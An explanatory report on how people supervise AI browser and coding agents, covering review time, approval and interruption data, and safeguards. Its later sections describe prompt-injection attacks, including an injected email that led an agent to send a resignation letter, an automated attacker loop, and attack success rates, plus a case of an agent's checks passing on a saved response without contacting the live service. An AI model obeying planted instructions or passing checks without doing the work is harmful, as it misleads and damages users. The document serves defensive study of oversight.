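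These figures give a rough idea of when a review is worthwhile. Suppose one answer in five is wrong, a review takes 3.9 minutes and catches 13 errors in 24, and fixing a caught error takes no time. Reviewing then saves time if a missed error would waste more than about 36 minutes. If the user could instead catch every error by watching the whole ten-minute run, that would take about 6 minutes longer than reviewing, so it would be better only if a missed error wasted more than about 65 minutes. People who watch don't catch every error, so the real threshold is higher.

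### Other measurements of review time

Zhang and colleagues found similar results when they tested HANSEL, a tool that picks out the pages that support an agent's answer and opens them as working web pages, with the agent's filters restored and the important text highlighted. They gave 14 people eight answers each, half of them wrong, and asked them to submit the right answer within five minutes. For half of the tasks, participants had the agent's answer, its source links and its trace. For the other half, they also had HANSEL.

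People who submitted the right answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. When the agent's answer was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Their average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without. As in the controlled study, a better display made people faster and more confident without clearly making them more accurate.

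Many people without HANSEL repeated the agent's work. In 10 of the 42 cases that ended with the right answer, they started by doing the task themselves in a browser. Others followed the trace like instructions, repeating the agent's sorting and filtering step by step. Reviewing this way can take as long as the original task. No one watched the same runs live in either this experiment or the controlled study, so we can't tell from them whether watching or reviewing catches more mistakes.

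Reviewing saves a larger share of the time on longer work. *GDPval* (2025) tests AI models on professional tasks and estimates how long an expert takes to assess their output. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an expert needs 404 minutes to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review a draft, or 27% as long. An expert who reviewed every draft could therefore work at most 3.7 times as fast, even if the model produced the drafts instantly.

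The real gain is smaller, because some drafts aren't good enough. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert reviewed every draft and did the job from scratch the other 61% of the time, the average would be about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. That estimate is pessimistic, since many of the weaker drafts probably needed only small repairs. But it assumes the expert notices everything wrong with a draft, and the browser experiments suggest people miss some errors.

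### Why a reasonable process misled people

In the design-probe study, people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". They were judging the plan, but most of the errors were in how the agent carried it out. For example, an agent looking for a gym with early classes might find the right park, list the gyms around it and open each timetable. These steps are sensible, but they don't show whether the agent read the timetables correctly. The flowchart, which shows the order of the steps and little else, had the lowest accuracy on wrong answers.

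Seeing evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed the information they would have relied on themselves. In the controlled study, people often checked the parts they could be certain about, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere.

The specification could also mislead people. The researchers made it by hand but followed the agent's trace, even when the trace was wrong. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick beside it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the extra confidence.

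Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations of AI answers on people who couldn't check the answers themselves. They gave high school graduates difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

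| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support this for one-sided explanations, though these increased acceptance of wrong answers only slightly. Traces made people more willing to accept right answers and had almost no effect on whether they accepted wrong ones. That is still a problem for a reviewer whose main job is to find errors, because the traces didn't help people find them.

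The arguments for and against did help, at least in this small sample. A browser agent could do something similar by reporting that it read only the first page of search results or couldn't find a youth price. Participants in the design-probe study asked for this kind of information, and some used the list of assumptions to find errors. One participant liked the specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find, and thought the other two summaries made the results seem more reliable than they were.

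### Quick and slow checks

A shopping cart is quick to check because the items, quantities, delivery address and total are all on one page. The user can probably compare them with what they wanted in less than a minute. A restaurant booking is also quick to check because the confirmation gives the date, time and number of people.

It takes much longer to check a claim that the agent found every option. In one design-probe task, the agent had to find gyms with fitness classes before 7 a.m. within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park in New York. It reported that there were none, but the benchmark's answer lists three. To confirm the agent's answer, a reviewer would have to repeat the whole task, finding every gym in the area and looking at its timetable. A participant in the controlled study described the problem as "trusting the model is doing this complete search, but I can't really check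 that."

Spot checks help with only some of these errors. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 software developers described supervising agents with spot checks instead of reviewing everything. In another design-probe task, the agent listed five gyms near a museum in West Virginia, but only two belonged on the list. A reviewer who checked one at random would have had a 60% chance of finding an error. But if the agent had listed only one of the two correct gyms, checking every entry would not have revealed that the other was missing.

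If a reviewer quickly repeats a long search and gets a different answer from the agent's, the reviewer may be the one who is wrong. *VeriWeb* (2025) reports that people creating a set of difficult web research tasks typically worked in sessions of one to two hours. When other people tried some of the tasks with a limit of 12 minutes, about as long as AI research agents took, they did much worse.

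Many errands need both kinds of check. If the agent books "the cheapest flight to Denver", the confirmation quickly shows whether it booked a flight to Denver, but not whether a cheaper one was available. The user can avoid this problem by asking for something easier to verify. "A direct flight on Friday for under $200" takes seconds to check, although the user may pay $190 when a $150 seat was available.

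### Finding out late

A mistake takes longer to fix when the user finds it at the end of a run than when they find it early. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people reviewing a run usually checked whether the result was right, found where the agent had gone wrong, told it how to correct the mistake, and then waited while it redid the work. Suppose a run has 12 steps and the first mistake is at step 3. The reviewer goes through three steps to find it, and the agent then redoes ten. At 28 seconds a step, the redoing takes almost five minutes. If the user had checked after step 4, the agent would have redone only two steps, in less than a minute.

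Zhou and colleagues compared checking only at the end with checking at points chosen by their model, in a study of 48 people and simulated agents that edited images, filled shopping carts and played a cooking game. Checking at the chosen points reduced the time to finish a task correctly by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. That time includes the agent's working time, so someone who leaves while the agent redoes its steps loses less of their own time, but still has to come back and review the run again.

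Users can also cause this problem by changing their minds. Several participants in the live study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues changed the task after seeing part of the result. Some added food to an order after seeing the menu, and others wanted a list in a different format. A user who is watching when the menu appears can add a side dish straight away, but one who returns after the agent has chosen a restaurant, filled the cart and worked out the delivery may have to discard correct work. Four participants wanted to go back to a particular step, change it and continue from there, which Magentic-UI didn't allow.

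Late changes are especially likely when the user couldn't have described the goal fully at the start. Two people in the study by Zhou and colleagues had to decide whether an agent was wrong to choose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport connections. A user who saw both hotels during the run could have chosen one in a few seconds, but a user who checks only at the end has to decide whether the difference is worth another run.

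A review afterwards, however careful, can't unsend a message or guarantee that a payment will be recovered, so actions like these need a check before the agent takes them. Other actions can be reversed for a limited time, and the review has to happen within it. If a hotel allows free cancellation until 6 p.m., a user who discovers a mistaken booking at 7 p.m. may have to pay for it.

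## How closely users supervise when they can choose

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers asked people to supervise an agent or check its work. Outside experiments, people decide how much supervising and checking to do. The best records of these choices come from coding agents, which write and run software for the user, because the companies that sell them can count how often users approve an action or stop the agent.

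### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. For agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, they couldn't tell which actions belonged to the same run. Privacy rules kept them from reading the interactions, so an AI model made judgments such as how complex a task was and whether a person was involved.

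By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approve. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times did this in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

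Most turns were too short for the user to do much else. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and the new users worked differently.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. In 35% of the cases where it stopped itself, it was offering the user a choice between approaches. Someone who gives an agent a hard task and leaves will therefore probably find it waiting for an answer, though Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

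### From approving to monitoring?

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but they let it work and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action in advance. The main evidence is that experienced users auto-approve more and also interrupt more, whereas people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

The rise in auto-approve has several other possible explanations. The figures compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who disliked letting the agent run may have quit long before their 750th session. The data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start. Some users may also have needed time to find the setting,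 as Anthropic acknowledges, and others may have turned it on because they tired of approving actions.

The rise in interruptions is harder to explain away, but it could happen without anyone paying closer attention. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, while a user with auto-approve on has to interrupt. Suppose people's habits in each mode stay the same, sessions have similar numbers of turns, and only the share of auto-approved sessions grows, from 20% to 40%. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% of turns, people would have to interrupt 1% of turns when approving manually and 21% when using auto-approve. That gap is so large that switching modes probably isn't the whole explanation. Separate interruption rates for the two modes would show whether it is, but the post doesn't give them.

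Experienced users may also give the agent more to do in each turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a novice's prompt set off about five actions and an expert's about twelve. If new and experienced users differ in the same way, the interruption rate per action falls with experience, from one in 100 to one in 133. The comparison is rough because the follow-up rated people's knowledge of the task, and a long-time Claude Code user can still be a novice at a task.

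In 32% of interruptions, people were correcting the agent or giving it missing technical information. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3 turns out of 100. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. They may still have been watching those turns and found nothing to correct.

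Interviews suggest that monitoring is looser. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in the summer of 2025. The developers rarely followed an agent as it worked, and most never made a point of looking at its reasoning. They glanced at the log or noticed that a run was taking unusually long. One said that redirecting an agent didn't correct it, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Someone who works this way would add to Anthropic's interruption count without watching the agent closely.

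These developers did much of their supervising before and after the run. They banned certain actions, agreed on a plan, and broke large jobs into small ones they could test separately. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that monitoring seemed unnecessary on small jobs because the agent soon finished and the developer could check the result. How closely developers checked the code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line of serious software, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

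Anthropic's data is good evidence that many people stop approving individual actions, but weak evidence that they watch the agent instead. People also seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Among agents that customers built, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

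### Why people look more or less closely

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people who use AI agents in software work how they decide what to permit. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, whom they found through industry contacts, social media and Reddit. Eight of the 115 said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, and so skipped the questions about it. The other 107 described how they supervised agents, and could choose more than one answer:

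| Way of supervising | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits before the run | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

The top figure and the figure for little monitoring add up to more than 100%, so at least 9% of people gave both answers. They presumably watch some runs and not others.

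Risk was the most common reason for looking closely. About 77% checked a request more carefully if it would let the agent write or delete something or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so if the request was unexpected. People looked less closely when the agent had been reliable, when it was working in an isolated environment, or when they were in a hurry. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything." This is worrying because a deadline doesn't make the agent any less likely to make a mistake.

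About a third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher because the answers were self-reported. On another question, 25.2% said their attention to permissions was limited or had declined, while 70.1% said they paid close attention. Yet only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, so some people apparently count skimming as close attention. Eight people skipped these questions. They may have missed the requests, in which case their answers could have lowered the figures further, or they may have used agents that never requested permission.

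People who can choose how to supervise don't necessarily supervise well. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some could write rules in advance to allow an action, block it or have the agent ask. They chose "ask" for most of the rules, so they still had to make those decisions during the run. Letting people write rules blocked fewer of the agent's oversteps than asking them to approve every action or leaving the decisions to an AI model. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

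### What is known about browser agents

All of these people were supervising software work or simulated actions. Nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's data on customers' agents also involved software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Developers can run code to see whether it works and throw it away if it doesn't. Anthropic suggests that in fields where checking the work is as hard as doing it, people may be slower to reduce their supervision or may supervise in some other way.

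People who delegate coding may also care less about the details. In the typical session in Anthropic's follow-up, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which file to change. When an agent buys groceries, the "how" decisions include which milk to buy, and a shopper may care more about that than a programmer cares about which file to change.

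No company seems to have published comparable counts of approvals and interruptions for a browser agent. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites Perplexity's research on its Comet browser, which found that people in knowledge-intensive occupations use the agent most. That finding doesn't show how closely they watch it. Even a count of approvals could mislead. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Comet runs on its own once the user starts it, whereas ChatGPT agent stopped for approval before sensitive operations. Comet users could therefore give fewer approvals without having chosen to supervise less.

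The closest substitute is the CowPilot study mentioned earlier, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. Twenty people did 20 web tasks each, half of them set by the researchers and half of their own choosing. CowPilot highlighted each action that it proposed, and people could let it continue, pause it or take over whenever they wanted. They fell into four groups:

- Some never intervened.
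- Some stepped in rarely, usually late in the task, and then tended to finish it themselves.
- Some stepped in often and passed control back and forth.
- Some stepped in earlier and briefly, and almost always handed control back.

People given the same freedom therefore supervised very differently. On tasks the researchers set, people took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves, and on tasks they had chosen, 0.9 of 7. But they earned 50 cents a task however closely they supervised, so they had a reason to leave the work to the agent. In addition, most of the tasks they chose were searches for information, in which a mistake does little harm. Someone who never intervenes while the agent looks up the price of a Honda might behave differently when it is about to buy one.

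The researchers then trained a model to predict when a person would intervene, and built a version of the agent that asked for help only at the predicted moments. Sixteen people tried it, 12 of them new to the study. They gave it an average of 5.25 out of 7 for whether they finished faster than they would have alone, compared with 4.05 for the original. But the general model the researchers developed these predictors from had caught only 21.6% of the steps where people intervened. People may have liked the new version because it interrupted them less, even if it stayed silent when they would have wanted to step in.

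An agent that works in a signed-in browser may also need to see the user's email or other personal information. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9% of practitioners said they would never let an agent see such information.

### How many agents one person can supervise

A user who stops watching one agent has time to start another. Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can handle with a measure called fan-out:

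agents per person = unattended time / interaction time + 1

If an agent works for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of the user's attention, the user can supervise an estimated 12/3 + 1 = 5 agents. While one agent works, the user can spend 3 minutes with each of the other four, then return to the first as it finishes.

The user has 12 minutes in every 15 for something else with one agent, but none with five. Fan-out is the number of agents at which supervision uses up all the time that delegation freed, so a user who wants to keep some of that time must run fewer agents than the formula allows.

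The formula also assumes that no two agents need help at the same time. If all five need it at minute 12, the last one waits 12 minutes while the user helps the others. With perfectly regular agents this happens only once, because the first queue spreads them out, but real runs vary in length, so agents keep needing help at the same time. In a standard queueing model, in which both times vary randomly around the same averages, an agent waits about 3.7 minutes each time it needs the user. The five agents then do about as much work as four that never had to wait. The user is idle about 20% of the time, but can't predict when.

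Interaction time includes working out what the agent has been doing. If that takes 2 minutes on each visit, interaction time rises from 3 minutes to 5 and fan-out falls from 5 to 3.4. The browser agent figures given earlier produce a similar fan-out of about 3.5, before counting the time to write instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's median errand took 9.9 minutes, and people in the controlled study took about 3.9 minutes to judge a finished run. However, those people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. The formula doesn't include the quality of the review, so users can always raise their fan-out by checking less.

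A faster agent lowers fan-out. If the run takes 3 minutes instead of 12 and the user still needs 3 minutes with it, one person can supervise only two agents instead of five. They get just as much done, because in both cases they can get at most one result every 3 minutes.

Programmers who run many coding agents report the same limit. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani (2026) argues that starting an agent takes almost no effort, but a person still has to judge its work and reconcile it with what the other agents did. He cites Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a job can run when many processors share it. If a fifth of the work has to go through one processor, the job can run at most five times as fast. In this case the user is that processor and handles 3 minutes in every 15, which gives a limit of five, the same as the fan-out estimate.

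Osmani thinks most people can properly review the work of only a low single-digit number of agents, although the software will let them start 20. If they start more than they can review, unreviewed work piles up or they begin approving it without forming an opinion. He is drawing on his own experience as a programmer and measured nothing, but the browser figures suggest a similar number.

He also recommends reviewing several agents in one sitting. Suppose the user starts all five together, leaves for 12 minutes, then spends 15 minutes reviewing them before starting again. The user gets five results every 27 minutes, compared with nine if the agents were perfectly staggered, but also gets 12 uninterrupted minutes away. This may well be better for someone who wants to free up time, even though the agents spend more time waiting.

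### Surveys of supervision time

People report spending a lot of time tending AI systems. A widely repeated figure of 6.4 hours a week comes from a survey by Glean, which sells AI software to businesses. *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), Glean's announcement of the results, covers 6,000 full-time digital workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In it, Glean says that a lack of context is reducing the gains from AI. The company has an interest in this explanation, because giving AI systems context from a company's own documents is a large part of what it sells, but the survey may still be accurate.

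Glean calls the work "botsitting". According to *The supervision paradox*, a newsletter article about the survey, the term covers giving an AI system missing context, checking its output and cleaning up its mistakes. The 6.4 hours therefore include the earlier categories of instructing, reviewing and repairing, so they can't show how long people spend watching. The survey also covered AI use at work in general, not just browser agents.

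Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* says that botsitting takes up more than half of the 11 hours workers save each week, which would leave them a gain of 4.6 hours. But if the workers had already subtracted botsitting when they estimated their savings, they gain all 11. People are also poor judges of such savings. The newsletter cites a 2025 experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. Those tools are now old, but the workers in Glean's survey were making the same kind of estimate.

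Workers who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those Glean classed as low achievers. *The supervision paradox* takes this to mean that getting more out of AI and supervising it well are the same skill. The high achievers may instead have had more demanding work, which needed more checking and left more room for improvement. They also rated their own results, and checking more may have made them more confident that the work was good.

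The newsletter also cites a January 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. Only 48% of developers said they always checked AI output before shipping it, and 38% said that reviewing it took more effort than reviewing a colleague's work. If checking is hard and many people skip it, a low figure for supervision time could mean either that the AI needed little supervision or that it didn't get enough.

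The newsletter's editor describes running six agents in parallel and spending a lot of time tending them. Two had instructions to make their own decisions without ever stopping for questions, and to report those decisions at the end. The editor thought this suited those two agents' work, but not most work that people have to deliver to someone else.

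## What protects the user when nobody is watching

Someone running six agents can't follow them all and may not read every trace afterwards, so they have to rely partly on other protections. Limits on the agent's access come before the run, automatic monitors operate during it, and records, refunds and complaints come afterwards. In the earlier formula, these protections should reduce the chance of an unseen error or the harm it does, without adding much watching time.

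### Limits set before the run

The simplest limit is to keep the agent out of the user's accounts. Atlas had a logged-out mode, in which the agent could browse and click but couldn't use the user's logins. If a page contained an instruction to forward the user's latest email, the agent would find a login page instead of an inbox. In December 2025, OpenAI recommended this mode for any task that didn't need an account, and otherwise advised users to sign in only to the sites the task required. Willison called logged-out mode "very smart". He often lets coding agents operate a browser without access to his logins.

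But logged-out mode doesn't work for the many errands that need an account. It also doesn't protect details that the user types into the request, or stop a page from steering the agent towards a worse product. Stuckey recommended logged-in mode for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, but even a trusted site can display a stranger's text, such as an email in Gmail.

Software can also restrict which sites the agent visits. OpenAI blocked Operator from some sites and trained it to refuse certain risky tasks, such as bank transactions. OpenAI reports that Operator refused 94% of these tasks in a test. A block works even if the model makes a bad decision, whereas a refusal requires the model to recognise the task as risky.

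A list of permitted sites doesn't control what the agent carries from one to another. Since 1995, browsers have had a same-origin policy, which generally stops one website from reading another's data, but an agent may be able to read both. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes tests of seven browsers by University of Washington researchers. In four of them, text planted on one page could make the agent read data from another site. If the user permits both a bank and a discussion forum in the same run, text in a forum post might make the agent read the bank balance. Doing the two jobs in separate runs, with separate logins, would avoid this.

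A spending limit caps the loss from a bad purchase. A prepaid card with $50 on it will decline a $500 order, even if instructions on a web page led the agent to place it, but it will still pay for the wrong $40 shoes. The limit also does nothing about mistakes that don't involve money. Of the five serious errors in OpenAI's test of Operator, only one, the food order, involved money.

Limits on actions are harder to define. As Chen and colleagues point out, even a basic action like a click can confirm something destructive, so permission to click covers both opening a menu and deleting an account. Limits are easier to set when a website offers named functions, as WebMCP allows, because the user could permit a flight search but not a purchase. Even then, a login often gives the agent more power than the user meant to delegate. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a shared calendar, where access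 doesn't imply authority to cancel another person's meeting. They want permissions to specify whose affairs the agent may change, as well as which files or accounts it may use.

### Monitors that can pause the agent

Operator's automatic monitor paused the run if it detected a possible prompt injection on the screen. OpenAI tested it on 77 injection attempts in January 2025. The monitor caught 99% of them, and 90% of its alarms were correct. The one attempt it missed was a borderline case that Operator didn't follow.

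The monitor also wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 screens from normal browsing, or about one in 300. If these false alarms occur independently, a run with 15 screens has about a 5% chance of at least one. If each takes the user 2 minutes to deal with, false alarms add an average of 6 seconds per run, far less than watching for 15 minutes. However, a background run may wait for hours until the user sees the alarm.

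False alarms matter more if real attacks are rare. If one screen in 100,000 contained an injection, the monitor would raise about 340 false alarms for every correct one. A user who has dismissed hundreds of harmless warnings might well dismiss the one that matters. The 90% precision figure doesn't reflect this because attacks were much more common in the test than they probably are on the web.

The recall figure may also be optimistic. OpenAI raised it from 79% to 99% in one day, after testers discovered new attacks. Until then, the monitor had been missing about a fifth of the attacks.

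False alarms are still a problem for newer detectors. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested 16 models on 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair were identical except that one contained an injection, so a detector couldn't do well by treating every strange-looking page as an attack. Even the most advanced models raised many false alarms. BrowseSafe-Guard, a specialised detector, was cheaper, faster and more accurate overall. *BrowseSafe++* warns that attacks on real websites may differ from those in the test.

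### OpenAI's automated attacker

Developers also use software to find attacks before criminals do. In December 2025, OpenAI described an AI attacker that it had trained to break into Atlas's agent. The attacker worked in a loop:

1. It wrote an injection, such as a malicious email.
2. A simulator ran the agent to see how it would respond.
3. The attacker received the agent's actions and private reasoning, and used them to improve the injection.
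4. After several rounds, it committed to a final version.

OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks that worked, and used those attacks to improve monitors and other protections. OpenAI should have an advantage over outside attackers because they can't see the agent's private reasoning.

In one of the attacks, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter instead. Logged-out mode couldn't have helped, because the task required access to email. OpenAI advises users to give specific instructions instead of telling the agent to take "whatever action is needed" on their emails, but the request for an out-of-office reply was already specific. Allowing the agent to save drafts but not send them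 would have kept the letter from going out.

OpenAI said it had sent the retrained agent to all Atlas users, but didn't publish attack-success rates from before and after the training. It also wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. Two months earlier, Willison had objected more strongly that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. But he liked OpenAI's ability to watch for attacks across all its users. If OpenAI detects a new attack on one user and blocks it quickly, most others may never encounter it.

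### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for browser agents. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The improved safeguards also cut the rate for the weaker Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% to 1.9%, so in this test they made more difference than the choice of model.

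VentureBeat reported a rate of 31% before safeguards for a later model, Opus 4.8. That doesn't necessarily mean the newer model was weaker. The figures for Opus 4.5 count individual attacks, but a test can instead count the environments in which any attack works. If one attack in 100 succeeds in every environment, counting attacks gives 1% and counting environments gives 100%.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported a much better result for Opus 5. No attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic says resistance to prompt injection improved more than anything else in its agent safety tests. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes in 129 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers look for whatever works instead of choosing at random.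 The figures also don't cover the newer models Anthropic has released since.

Gray Swan, a security firm, runs tests in which an attacker can try repeatedly. The table includes its results, which The Decoder reported, including in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. It also includes Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer, from VentureBeat. The tests differ, so only rows from the same test are comparable.

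| Model and test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, later Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, later Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

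Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can practise on their own copy of the agent and publish only the attack that works. The first attack a user encounters may therefore come after many practice attempts.

Gray Swan is independent of the developers but works closely with them. It built its public competition with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Participants try to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking data or making payments. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a test that the organisers built from 2,679 successful attacks in one competition. They keep most of the attacks private but give each participating developer those that worked on its own models. This helps the developers fix weaknesses, but a later model could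 then do better on these attacks than on new ones.

Other outside researchers continue to break these products. In June 2026, the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, to bypass their guardrails (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). In July, four teams broke AI agents within ten days, and Claude for Chrome was among the targets (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). The BragJack attack came in September, after Anthropic's result of zero. It uses a malicious browser extension to manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge and other browsers, including Claude in Chrome (Ofonagoro, 2026, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*). An agent that ignores instructions on web pages could still be vulnerable to it. These demonstrations show that attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed.

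Users also can't easily compare companies. VentureBeat looked at safety documents from four developers around May 2026. Anthropic gave injection results for browsing and three other kinds of work. OpenAI gave one score, which covered connections to other apps under known attacks, and Google gave none. Meta used a set of 97 agent tasks.

A low attack success rate may be acceptable to one user but still worry a company. Suppose one run in 1,000 meets a strong attack and 2% of those attacks succeed. Someone who gives the agent ten tasks a day would suffer a successful attack about once in 14 years, while a company whose agent handles a million tasks a day would see 20 a day. The 1 in 1,000 is invented, and without a real figure for how often agents meet attacks, nobody can turn these test results into a risk per run.

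### Choices the user never saw

An injection monitor doesn't look for ordinary mistakes, such as Magentic-UI's assumption that a family lived outside Washington State, which involved no attacker. A useful monitor would have flagged that assumption to the user.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI monitors can find such choices. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, uses software engineering rather than browsing. It has three parts, with 100 examples each:

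- SpecGAP removes several requirements from a task description. The monitor has to find the places where the code depends on something the description no longer specifies, such as how to score unanswered questions.
- SilentSwap changes five documented behaviours in a program while making sure that the existing tests still pass. For example, the program might accept answers that are similar to the right one instead of requiring an exact match.
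- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent did. The monitor sees the session up to that point and has to identify the decision, such as deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

Human reviewers checked the answer key and agreed on at least 92% of the items in each part. Sun and colleagues then tested eight AI models as monitors, first with the ordinary code or trace and then with a graph that grouped related evidence and linked it to its source. Building the graph required no extra training. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the eight models, where 1 is perfect.

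| What the monitor had to do | Ordinary record | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the missing requirements | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| Explain the silent changes | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| Identify the decision the user objected to | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |
| Cite at least one right piece of evidence for that decision | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

The last row is the easiest to interpret. Even with the graph, the best monitors pointed to a relevant piece of evidence in only 61 of 100 sessions. The other three rows are scores from two AI judges, so they aren't simple percentages of choices found. A monitor could also lose marks in FeedbackTrace for pointing out a different choice that the user would have wanted to know about.

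Sun and colleagues also added the review system to OpenAI's Codex agent and tried it on five research tasks based on known problems. In one, the agent's checks of an online service had passed because they reused a saved response, and the agent had never contacted the live service. Codex told the user about the five problems only when the reviews were added. Five selected cases can't show how often this would work, but they show the kind of warning that could help someone who has been away.

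### Blind spots and fatigue

An AI monitor may overlook the same things as the agent it checks. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 10% of runs and the monitor catches 80% of errors in general. If the two fail independently, errors get past the monitor in 2% of runs. But if the monitor does worse on the cases where the agent fails, and catches only 20% of those errors, they get through in 8% of runs.

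Shi and DiFranzo say this can happen when the monitor and the agent share a model, a goal or the same evidence. Using a different model solves only part of the problem. An agent that never scrolls down to the tuna appetizers takes no screenshot of them, so a monitor that sees only the agent's screenshots can't list those appetizers either. The monitor might notice that the agent skipped a section, but it would have to open the page itself to check the list. Unlike a prepaid card, a monitor that reads web pages may also be vulnerable to instructions planted in them.

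Monitoring software can inspect every screen before the agent's next action, at any hour, without leaving for a meeting or losing concentration as Mackworth's radar operators did.

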